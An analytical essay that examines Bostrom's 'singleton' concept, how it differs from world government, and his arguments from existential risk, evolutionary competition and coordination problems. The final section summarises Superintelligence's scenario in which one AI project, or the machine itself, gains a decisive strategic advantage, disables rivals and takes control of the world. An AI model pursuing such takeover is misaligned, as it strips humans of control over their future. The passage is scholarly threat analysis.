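# The singleton concept and the charge that it advocates world government

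## What a singleton is and how it differs from a world government

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no rival able to challenge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word to writing about humanity's long-term future in 2002, and he and later authors have discussed such an order as one way to secure human survival. Some readers take this as analysis that defines a technical term and makes some claims about when a singleton might arise and what it could do, while others take it as a political programme. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, named Bostrom in a lecture among people who "argue for world government to stop science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025).

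### Bostrom's definition and his examples

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Given only these two powers, most readers would picture a larger version of a state, since states tax people, draw borders and put down rivals.

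Bostrom's examples of a singleton include two kinds of state, a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. Both qualify because the definition concerns how many agencies stand at the top and what they can do, not who chose them or how they treat people. A friendly superintelligent machine would also qualify if it were so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans, as would a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave people alone, so that they hardly noticed it from day to day. Some singletons might have the vices of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to micromanage, but Bostrom warns against assuming that all would. A singleton could also contain many agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and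 its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does.

The last two examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts the shared values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. In the other, everyone comes to follow a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can monitor one another and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders lose more by staying out than by joining, so the rest join out of self-interest. For the result to be a singleton, Bostrom adds, the code must also be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society.

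In his view, all the singletons in this mixed collection share the ability to solve global coordination problems. In these situations, such as an arms race, each party pursues its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He wants one word for the whole collection because he thinks that species with this ability may develop very differently in the long run from species without it.

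### Whether a moral code can be an agency

The moral code works roughly like a state's legal system in that it covers everyone, depends on monitoring and penalises disobedience. It plausibly also has the first of Bostrom's two powers, because a would-be defector faces the combined disfavour of everybody else. Unlike a state, it has no officials whom people can petition or vote out, and nobody decides what it will require next year.

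That gap matters because Bostrom defined a singleton by a *decision-making* agency. If somebody invents a weapon that the code has no rule for, followers who interpret the code differently will act differently, and coordination will fail when they need it. Either the code must already settle such cases, which is a lot to ask of any code, or its followers need a procedure for settling them, and a body that issues binding rulings for the whole world is the beginning of a government. The example of shared values has a similar difficulty. If all people valued only their own wealth, they would in one sense share a value, but they would still fight over wealth. The values have to direct everyone towards the same state of the world, and even then people with identical aims can disagree about the facts.

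In these two cases, therefore, "agency" means only that the world's inhabitants act as one agent would, however that comes about. Later explanations use this thin meaning explicitly. Pablo's entry for the term on the Effective Altruism Forum requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents.

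On that reading a moral code can be a singleton without contradiction, but the term then covers two very different forecasts. A forecast that humanity will one day act as a coherent whole is much weaker, and much less alarming, than a forecast that one organisation will rule it. Because the word applies to both, a defender of Bostrom can retreat to the harmless cases when challenged, and a critic can quote a sentence about singletons in general as though it concerned a world state.

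### World government and global governance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) gives the usual meaning of that term: all humankind united under one common political authority. Richard Falk, a scholar of international relations whom the entry quotes, lists the minimum features. Third parties settle all disputes peacefully and according to law, and the states have no choice about submitting to them. States and regions disarm completely. A global legislature makes laws and has the means to enforce them, and there is some form of centralized leadership. (Falk himself thought humane governance both likelier and more desirable without such a government.)

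Bostrom calls the concept of a singleton "much broader and more abstract" than that of a world government, which is only one type of singleton among many. The machine, the shared values and the moral code, for example, require no political institution. *Singleton*, an entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, adds that a singleton need not support a civilization and might obliterate one on coming to power. An artificial intelligence that killed everyone and then controlled the planet would be a singleton, but hardly a government, since it would have nobody to govern.

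A world government may also not be a singleton. Bostrom's example is a government of the whole Earth with independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach. The colonists could arm themselves or refuse to join an agreement, and the government on Earth might be unable to stop them. It would then lack the first power, and it would not be the only agency at the highest level. The relevant domain is whatever lies within reach, not a planet as such, so many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart for any causal contact. A weak world government would not be a singleton even if it had no rivals in space. A federation might have all of Falk's features when it was founded and still be unable to prevent a large member from seceding and rearming. A world government is therefore a singleton only when it has no rival within reach and can prevent one from emerging.

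Global governance is a looser notion than a singleton or a world government. The Commission on Global Governance's *Our Global Neighborhood* (1995) describes governance as all the ways people and institutions, public and private, handle their common affairs. It states that an adequate system of global governance does not imply world government or world federalism. Benedict's *Global Governance* (2015) describes an order that emerges from institutions, norms, formal agreements and informal mechanisms. Anne-Marie Slaughter, also quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is drawn to global governance because it offers regulation "without coercion". National regulators who exchange information across borders are already taking part in global governance without forming a world government.

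Bostrom does not always keep to these distinctions. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the present world as having a limited capacity for global governance, meaning that it has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. One remedy it considers is a global institution able to impose its will on any nation, which goes far beyond regulation without coercion. Bostrom's 2005 note had called the League of Nations and the United Nations efforts to institute "limited forms of world government", although the Commission on Global Governance treated the United Nations as central to a system that stops short of one. A reader who meets "global governance" in Slaughter and then in Bostrom could easily underestimate how much power Bostrom has in mind, while one who comes from his looser use of "world government" could make the opposite mistake.

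### Existential risk and existential security

The word "singleton" first appeared in a paper about threats to humanity's survival, in an appendix on where future evolution might lead. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but "endurable" in his classification, because humanity could eventually recover. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would meet the second half of the definition. People who want to reduce existential risk therefore have reason to fear some singletons and possibly to want others.

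The definition of existential catastrophe is less settled than the term's frequent use suggests. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and asks, among other things, whether it should be defined as a loss of potential or of expected value (the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities).

Existential security is the condition in which the danger has passed for good. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, describes it as a place where existential risk is "low and stays low". *What is existential security?*, a forum post that collects and comments on his passages, sets out the arithmetic behind the second half of that phrase. If the risk stood at 1% in every century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, and its chance of surviving 500 centuries would be below 1%. Now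 let the risk fall by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

however long the series runs. The product stays well above zero because the yearly or centennial risks, added together without end, come to only 10%. A constant risk would also do if it were minute enough: by the post's estimate, one chance in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

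This calculation doesn't depend on who governs. Many independent states could satisfy it if they kept the risk falling. A singleton is another candidate for holding the risk down for so long, because it could apply safeguards everywhere at once and, as Bostrom speculated in 2005, might be perpetually stable. However, its stability would help only if it were a good singleton.

### Five kinds of claim

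Whether anyone in this literature advocates a singleton or a world government depends on the kind of claim they make. There are five kinds, ordered from least to most committed.

- Definition: the author fixes the meaning of a word, as Bostrom does when he says what a singleton is.
- Forecast: the author says what will probably happen, as Bostrom does with his "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks "more likely true than not".
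- Conditional claim: the author says what would be necessary or preferable if certain premises held, as when Bostrom writes that people who value living in a sovereign state may reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative is something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust.
- Pro tanto reason: the author gives a reason that counts in favour of something but that other reasons may outweigh, as when Bostrom calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would offer "a considerable reason in favor" of them while declining to judge the overall balance.
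- Recommendation: the author says that people should bring something about, all things considered, as Albert Einstein did in 1946 with the sentence "A world government must be created", which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry quotes.

Advocacy ordinarily means the last of these. A conditional claim becomes a recommendation only if the author adds that its premises are true and that nothing outweighs its conclusion. Bostrom does make recommendations. *Existential Risks* calls for a framework for international action, a gradual move towards an integrated international security system, and readiness to use force, as a last resort, against a country that refuses to regulate a technology able to destroy humanity. These are strong proposals, and the last would override national sovereignty, but none of them is a proposal to create a singleton.

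Some claims are hard to place on the scale. One of the policy aims in a paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn is "conditional stabilization", which *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* summarises as the ability to establish a singleton, or a regime of intensive global surveillance, if a catastrophic failure of coordination makes it necessary. Although the power is meant for use only in that case, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn already consider it desirable to have it ready, and a government that held it might not wait for such a failure.

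Critics also reply that an author can influence politics without making a final recommendation. A forecast can make an outcome seem inevitable and resistance pointless. A long series of pro tanto reasons, all on one side, can shift opinion even if each comes with a disclaimer. The economist Robin Hanson, an admirer of Bostrom, wrote in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a consistent theme of Bostrom's work has been "future problems where more governance could help". Bostrom concedes in the 2019 paper that he hardly discusses the potential downsides of stronger policing and governance, because he considers them already well known. That is a fair defence when the readers are philosophers who will also read the other side, but a weaker one if officials rely on the paper alone.

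In Thiel's version of the reply, a tyrant gains power through fear. In the lectures that Reason obtained, he said that the Antichrist, his figure for a coming world tyrant, would do so "by talking about Armageddon non-stop". According to Fortune (2026), an essay Thiel later published describes the same figure as someone who appeals to existential risk to justify sweeping authority. If he is right, warnings about extinction could help build a world state even when the people giving them don't want one. That causal claim needs evidence about what readers and governments did after hearing the warnings. Anyone can check his separate claim, that Bostrom and others "argue for world government", against their books and papers.

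## Bostrom's early papers: evolution, coordination and a forecast

Bostrom set out his early views on singletons in three texts published between 2002 and 2006. The earliest, *Existential Risks*, lists policy recommendations in its main text and argues in an appendix that humanity may one day need a singleton. A critic who reads the paper as advocacy therefore has to connect the argument to the recommendations.

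### What Bostrom recommended in 2002

Bostrom calls his recommendations tentative. He first asks for more research, since by his account scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. He then asks for a framework for international action. Protection against extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay, so each country has a motive to leave the cost to others. National laws are also a weak defence, because a few unscrupulous countries could still develop a destructive form of nanotechnology after most others had outlawed it. Strategic bargaining might make it impossible to bribe all of these countries into a treaty, even one that would leave every country better off.

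Bostrom's recommendation on the use of force is the one most likely to alarm readers. He imagines that a leading laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that can construct a wide range of objects atom by atom. An assembler makes it much easier to build self-replicating robots that destroy the biosphere than to build a defence against them. Plans for such robots may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom proposes that responsible states agree on temporary limits and thorough monitoring, and put pressure on any state that refuses to sign. If persuasion failed, they would have to threaten or use force. The intervention should go no further than the danger requires, and it may be right to compensate the people of the offending country, many of whom bear little or no blame. He wants the public to consider such a case in advance because democracies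 find it hard to act without public support, and the first disaster might leave no survivors.

On the five-step scale this is a recommendation, although Bostrom recommends readiness, and an actual attack would have to meet all the conditions in his example. The recommendation also assumes a world without a singleton, because it involves a powerful nation or a coalition acting against another sovereign state, and a singleton would have no other sovereign within reach.

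Bostrom also sees a "strong prima facie case" for vigorously pursuing intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance, partly because they make regulation easier to enforce. In a footnote he goes further and judges these technologies worth promoting on balance, while granting that dictators could use surveillance. His safeguard is the two-way transparency that the writer David Brin advocates, in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them. He names peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper as further goals.

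The proposal that comes closest to a singleton is an integrated international security system. Bostrom thinks it advisable for governments to shift gradually from seeking national security through unilateral strength to building a system that can prevent arms races and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He leaves open which policies would achieve this. The system would need real power over its members' weapons, but it would not need to control taxation and territory or put down every challenge to its supremacy. States could run it under a treaty and remain independent in other matters, so it would not be a singleton, though it could grow into one.

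A critic can strengthen the case with Bostrom's reasons for the proposal. Bostrom lists "evolution into oblivion" among the dangers that may call for a coordinated global strategy "even more than nuclear weapons". In the appendix, he explains this danger and says that a singleton may be the only way to avoid it. Someone who reads the passages together could take the security system as a first step toward a singleton, though Bostrom does not make that connection himself. He offers the appendix as a "suggestive narrative", not a proof, and says in its last step that whether a singleton will ever form is "an open question".

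### How evolution could destroy what people value

The appendix outlines, in eleven short steps, a companion paper that circulated in draft in 2001 and was published as *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004). In it, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution and technology will continue to improve things because they have so far produced minds, language and rising living standards. He replies partly that this progress may have been luck. If life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, all observers would still find themselves on planets where it survived and see a history of progress. He adds that even if past progress was close to inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last.

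He describes two ways in which they could end, both involving uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. In the Mindless Outsourcers scenario, engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can then hire an arithmetic module, later a language module, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose ground. At the end there may be great wealth and intricate organisation with nobody conscious to benefit from it, which Bostrom calls in a sense "an uninhabited society". He does not object to machines replacing biological humans as such, provided that the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

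In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives without most of what makes it worth having. Humour, love, art, sport and friendship were useful to human ancestors, and people now enjoy them for their own sake. In a different economy, the fittest agents might do nothing but repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom explains why people today do not live like this. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does, because human desires are adapted to an older environment. Human reproduction is also slow, so for two centuries economies have grown faster than populations and average incomes have risen. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers could double within days. No economy could keep up, because even a civilisation that spread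 through space at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while its population could grow exponentially. Without limits on copying, average income would fall to subsistence and agents could not afford hobbies.

He also considers whether play and art might survive as advertisements. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy peacock can sustain it, and a good joke might likewise show that its teller has a good mind. He doubts that this would be enough. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might also prove its qualities using fewer resources than any display. Some extravagant signals have little value in themselves anyway, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

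### Why prevention and the market fail

Bostrom calls conscious agents that keep such interests "eudaemonic agents"; in 2002 he had called them "hobbyists". Competitors can outcompete the hobbyists in two senses. The hobbyists may lose what they have and die out, or keep it and even grow richer while their share of the world's resources shrinks towards zero. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the competitors would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives.

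One remedy would be to prevent the competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes could keep copies of an upload exact, but agents also change when they learn, enhance themselves or exchange modules, and the results may be unpredictable. A society that wanted complete safety might have to forbid individual experiments and all social reorganisation, and Bostrom considers such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it paid, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

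Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that hobbyists could instead rely on the market, where people who value music and friendship can spend their own money on them. More powerful agents might rob the hobbyists, openly or by influencing legislation. The values of the hobbyists or their descendants might drift. Free-riding is also a problem, because a million people may all want hobbyists to exist in the far future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

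The remaining option is to change which types thrive. In biology, a fitness function describes how well each type reproduces in a given environment, and laws and taxes are part of the environment. A government could ban outsourcing, but this would lose its benefits, so Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise hobbyists. He does not want to favour hobbyists in every niche, because robots without consciousness, for example, might increase total wealth so much that hobbyists ended up with more even if their share fell.

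### A worked example of the tax and its limits

An invented example makes the argument easier to check. Suppose that two types start with equal wealth. Workers reinvest everything and grow by 10% per period, while hobbyists spend a little on conversation and music and grow by 9%. After *n* periods, the hobbyists' wealth as a fraction of the workers' wealth is

(1.09 / 1.10)ⁿ

This fraction halves about every 76 periods. After 500 periods it is 0.0104, so the hobbyists hold about 1% of what the workers hold. Their own wealth has multiplied about five billion billion times, so they have lost only in relative terms. But if the world's resources are fixed and the two types divide them in these proportions, the hobbyists' holdings have fallen from half of everything to about a hundredth, and they continue to shrink.

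If a government takes a tenth of the workers' gains and spends it on something that adds nothing to growth, the workers' growth rate falls to 10% × (1 − 0.1) = 9%, and the two types keep equal shares indefinitely. A subsidy achieves the same result with a lower tax rate. If the government gives a twentieth of the workers' gains to the hobbyists, the workers grow by 10 − 0.5 = 9.5% and the hobbyists by 9 + 0.5 = 9.5%.

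A neighboring jurisdiction starts at the same size, has only workers and no such tax, and grows by 10% per period. If the first jurisdiction uses the tax without the subsidy, it grows by 9%, and after 500 periods it holds about 1% of what its neighbor holds. With the subsidy it grows by 9.5%, and holds about 10% of what its neighbor holds after 500 periods and 1% after 1,000. The hobbyists have kept their share of the first jurisdiction, but that jurisdiction is now a tiny part of the world. Workers would also have a reason to move to the neighboring jurisdiction, which would make the decline faster.

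This is why Bostrom thinks a local power cannot control evolution. Selection between jurisdictions replaces selection between individuals. If uploads can reproduce in days, 500 periods might not be long. Governments that foresee the result may also cut their subsidies before any rival has overtaken them, so the damage could begin almost immediately. A singleton would avoid this because, with no outside competitor, it could accept slower growth without being overtaken.

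Bostrom makes the case for deliberately creating a singleton in what he calls a detour. He supposes that hobbyists and others fight over resources in shifting alliances, and that advanced agents can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan and control their motives. Some hobbyists might bargain their way into the winning alliance and be safe from then on. But that alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom writes that humanity could reach the same outcome with less waste and less risk of war "by creating a singleton".

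In context, that sentence offers a reason that other considerations could outweigh, though it looks like a recommendation when read alone. The reason is that a singleton formed directly would be better than one formed by war, if the premises of the evolutionary argument are true. The main thesis is that if unguided evolution would lead to one of the bad scenarios, only a singleton could prevent it. Bostrom says early on that there is no strong reason to think this condition either true or false. He closes by saying that what policies people should promote now is "a separate question", because creating a singleton might increase other risks, including that of a permanent oppressive regime over the whole world.

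Bostrom's wording can still be read as making a stronger claim. One section has the unconditional heading "Only a singleton could control evolution", and in it he suggests that better surveillance, political initiatives or a series of cataclysms could help a singleton to form. He is forecasting what might cause one, but a reader could use the forecast as a plan.

### Four coordination problems and a forecast

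In the note *What is a Singleton?*, which a journal printed in 2006, the evolutionary argument is only one of several. Bostrom lists four coordination problems that a world with many independent powers may be unable to solve:

- Arms races, which are expensive even in peacetime and could end in extinction if states compete with weapons based on nanotechnology.
- A race to colonise space, in which the competitors burn up resources merely to arrive first. Hanson had built a model that predicts this in the absence of a singleton.
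- Extreme inequality, if one state, group or person gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources.
- Evolution towards a future without much value, which a singleton could prevent by changing which types thrive.

The inequality problem differs from the rest because the privileged group might itself form a singleton. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly. He is comparing an early, relatively fair singleton with a late, unfair one, and a world with neither would be another option.

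Bostrom introduces the list as "one reason for favoring the development of a singleton (of a good type)", wording that all but makes it a pro tanto reason, one that other considerations could outweigh. He also gives several disadvantages but never weighs the two sides against each other. If a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, but the inhabitants of a bad singleton would have no other states to help them in these ways. The drawbacks of extra layers of bureaucracy might outweigh the benefits of coordination. Trying to impose a singleton by force on a world of strong rivals could be dangerous, though in some situations trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

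Bostrom's forecast is separate from this balance. He treats the singleton hypothesis as an open question, as he had in 2002, but now thinks it is probably true. He relies partly on the historical progression from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and then international organisations. Surveillance, reliable lie detection, artificial intelligence or an overwhelming lead in some technology might help a singleton to form. Cryptography might hinder the kinds that depend on strong central control. Support could grow if the coordination problems became more pressing, especially after a catastrophe, while "enlightened resistance" could reduce the chances of a singleton if the costs and risks outweighed the benefits.

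That last remark is evidence against reading the forecast as a demand, since someone who wanted a singleton under any circumstances would be unlikely to call resistance to it enlightened. The historical trend is weaker evidence for the forecast than it looks. Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the same growth in the scale of organisation but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Many entities have competed throughout human and pre-human history. Each increase in scale produced larger units that still had rivals, so a unit without any would be new. Political scientists have offered fuller theories of why a world state might form, but Bostrom relies only on the trend and on speculation about technology.

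### Does competition erode what people value?

The evolutionary argument assumes that competition would destroy most of what people value and that only a single top agency could stop it. History offers some support for a weaker version of the first assumption. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and uses the rise of agriculture as an example. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. Foragers never collectively chose this change, and they probably would have refused it if they could.

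Agricultural societies went on to produce literature, science and eventually the living standards that Bostrom cites as progress. In this example, a change that nobody chose was bad for those who lived through it but did not destroy everything of value. Assadi allows for such cases by not requiring an evolutionary future to be bad in his definition, and he leaves the question of its value to later work.

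In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk about a world of many competing AI systems, Millidge (2025) goes further and argues that competition created human values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight one another, so selection favoured affection and loyalty, as well as the anger that leads people to punish cheats. Fierce competition also does not have to make everyone alike. Plankton compete under harsh conditions in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single type has replaced all the others. Under what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, a type that becomes very common loses some of its advantage because rivals gain by specialising against it.

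Frequency-dependent selection would change the result of the worked example. Suppose that workers find hobbyists useful, perhaps as inventors, and that hobbyists become more valuable as they become rarer. If the hobbyists' growth rate rises from 9% to 10% by the time they hold a fifth of what the workers hold, their relative decline stops there, without a tax or a singleton. The 1% figure depends on the growth gap never closing. Bostrom gives no evidence that the gap would stay open forever, and says only that nobody can be confident it would close.

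Millidge's mechanism works only under certain conditions, most of which he lists himself. Agents must have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember one another and gain from trade. They must also be too limited to calculate in every case whether cheating will pay, since otherwise they would not need general rules such as "do not steal". Advanced AI systems, and uploads that merge and swap modules, might violate several of these conditions. Millidge grants that such agents might still have something recognisable as a civilisation but no values in the philosopher's sense. His argument makes erosion look less like a default but does not rule it out in the world Bostrom describes.

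Another objection is that the hobbyists fall behind because they spend early, not because their values differ. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, discusses the "strategy-stealing assumption" that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their competitors and use the proceeds differently at the end. If so, hobbyists could live like workers for 500 periods, grow by 10% and then spend half the world's wealth on music.

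Carlsmith doubts that the assumption always holds. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or exploit others, or may have to protect frail biological humans. He worries most about what he calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts will burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would not. Waiting is also risky for the hobbyists, since 500 periods of pretending to be workers might turn them into workers.

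Even a world of locusts might contain something good. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other, and Carlsmith notes that any sufficiently sophisticated mind that models itself might be conscious. He still rejects simply letting unrestrained competition happen, because he finds it plausible enough that the result would be terrible. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving locusts completely unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's expected value. That is a large loss, but far smaller than the near-total loss in Bostrom's scenarios, and the loss from a singleton that carried a substantial risk of permanent tyranny might be greater.

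### Other ways to stop it

The premise that only a singleton could help fails on one reading and proves little on another. Assadi names three conditions, any of which might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent actors, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. If the absence of all three makes such a future unavoidable, its probability is at least

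P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not defend particular numbers. As an illustration, setting each factor to one half gives a product of 12.5%. Someone who thinks only a world government could help would set the last two factors to 1 and get 50%. Much of the apparent need for a world government can therefore come from leaving out the alternatives. The danger is also hard to dismiss, because bringing the bound close to zero requires great confidence that at least one of the three conditions does not hold.

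Assadi draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom for an example of coordination without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one place along every day, so everybody had a turn at the best spots, and the fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. States have managed something similar on a global scale by limiting the use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

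These successes required less cooperation than Bostrom has in mind. A village can survive an occasional cheat, and the ozone layer can tolerate a few illegal factories. In the worked example, a single jurisdiction that stays outside the agreement and grows by 10% eventually dwarfs all the others, so the agreement has to include practically everyone and last indefinitely. Technology might make that easier by letting states place large sums in escrow, which they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines that enforce its terms. But a partner might sabotage the machines. In a 2015 programming contest that Assadi describes, entrants wrote software that looked honest to expert judges, for use in an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a state could claim credit for dismantling a weapon it had kept.

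Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of problem that Bostrom groups together in his list of four. In an arms race, or a colonisation race between parties who want to use what they win, everyone would prefer to slow down and would benefit from a credible agreement. Treaties are therefore a serious alternative to a singleton for ordinary arms races. Locusts like the race itself, so nobody can offer them a bargain, and others would have to prevent them from arising or growing powerful. The case for something with coercive power is strongest where some agents want the outcome that everyone else fears.

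Defence differs from treaties and coercion because it removes the need for agreement. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering because the sea long kept farmers away. In the worked example, a jurisdiction with 1% of its rival's wealth could keep its subsidies for ever if the rival could not conquer it. The hobbyists would then survive, but as a tiny minority, and workers would still take most of the unclaimed resources in space. Nobody knows whether defence will be strong enough. Carlsmith says people often assure him that defence will have the advantage in space, and their confidence surprises him.

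Researchers have also disputed the claim that competition between states must harm their inhabitants. At a 2025 workshop, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented joint work with Dafoe arguing that technological competition can sometimes push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which some equilibria preserve welfare. The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls his talk "a direct rebuttal", but gives the result only for two states. This is enough to show that rivalry does not always destroy welfare, but not what would happen with two hundred states or if new ones kept forming.

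Bostrom could answer some of these objections by pointing to his definition. In the 2004 paper he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, as well as the self-enforcing moral code, so a treaty that covered everyone, punished every breach and never collapsed would also be one. Assadi admits that the boundary is fuzzy and cannot say whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation of the 1780s. Under Bostrom's broad definition, "only a singleton could control evolution" nearly means that only lasting worldwide coordination could do it, which is plausible but doesn't particularly support a world government. Under a narrow definition the claim would support one, but treaties would be a counterexample. A strong defensive advantage is a counterexample to the survival part of the claim under either definition, because it leaves many independent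 powers in place.

It is also unclear whether a singleton could do the job. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that one could enforce its laws across a galaxy by giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and pass that desire on to their descendants. Earlier in the paper, he argued that nobody could reliably stop values from changing as agents learn, enhance themselves and combine. Preserving one desire may be easier than preserving a whole character, and he adds that a singleton could postpone colonisation until it had the technology. Still, the plan depends on keeping that desire from changing, which is a version of the problem that made him give up on prevention.

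Assadi is cautious about acting on this. If competition has shaped history more than choice has, he argues, people should doubt their power to redirect it. He also argues that moving towards a world government would increase the risk of global tyranny. In a footnote, he suggests that promoting coordination among independent states may be more promising.

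## Superintelligence: a singleton formed through a lead in AI

Bostrom's early papers described a singleton as arising mainly through politics, with an overwhelming lead in some technology as one of several possible causes. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) focuses on that lead. In the book's scenario, one project builds a machine that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody else can catch up. The project or the machine itself then takes control of the world, without needing the consent of other powers because they can no longer resist.

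### How a lead in AI could become decisive

The takeoff is the period in which a machine goes from human-level to far superhuman intelligence. Bostrom expects its speed to determine how many projects emerge with comparable power. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete it before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will ever be far enough ahead to dominate. At speeds in between, either outcome is possible.

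To estimate how large a lead might be, Bostrom looks at six technologies that mattered to the rival superpowers of the twentieth century. The closest follower was about 49 months behind the leader with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. Most of these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff, and all are shorter than a slow one.

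A lead of a few months could be enough even if the takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, each takeoff lasts a year, and the second project starts six months after the first. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover point, after which the system drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower does not reach its crossover until month 15. During those three months, the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", and can disable its rival.

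The example depends on the order of the slow and fast phases. If the first phase took three months and the second nine, the follower would pass its crossover in month 9, be a third of the way through the second phase when the leader finished, and might still be able to defend itself. Bostrom argues that growth will probably be fastest after the crossover, but he had no measurements to base this on, and he calls the scenario a serious possibility.

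Followers could also close the gap by copying the leader's ideas, and a government could tax the leader or break it up under anti-monopoly law. Bostrom doubts that copying would always work. A follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use advances that build on technology it lacks, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider in front. The leader could also guard its secrets or sabotage its competitors, and an AI has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

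States are a more serious obstacle. Bostrom expects that once prestigious scientists believe superintelligence is near, governments will nationalise projects at home and steal or destroy projects abroad. In 2014 he thought that intelligence agencies were hardly looking for such projects, and that AI research would be difficult to monitor because it required only a personal computer. The most advanced AI now needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which makes it easier to notice, and newer proposals for controlling it rely on this. But a state that seized the leading project might keep the lead for itself.

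### Whether the leader would use its advantage

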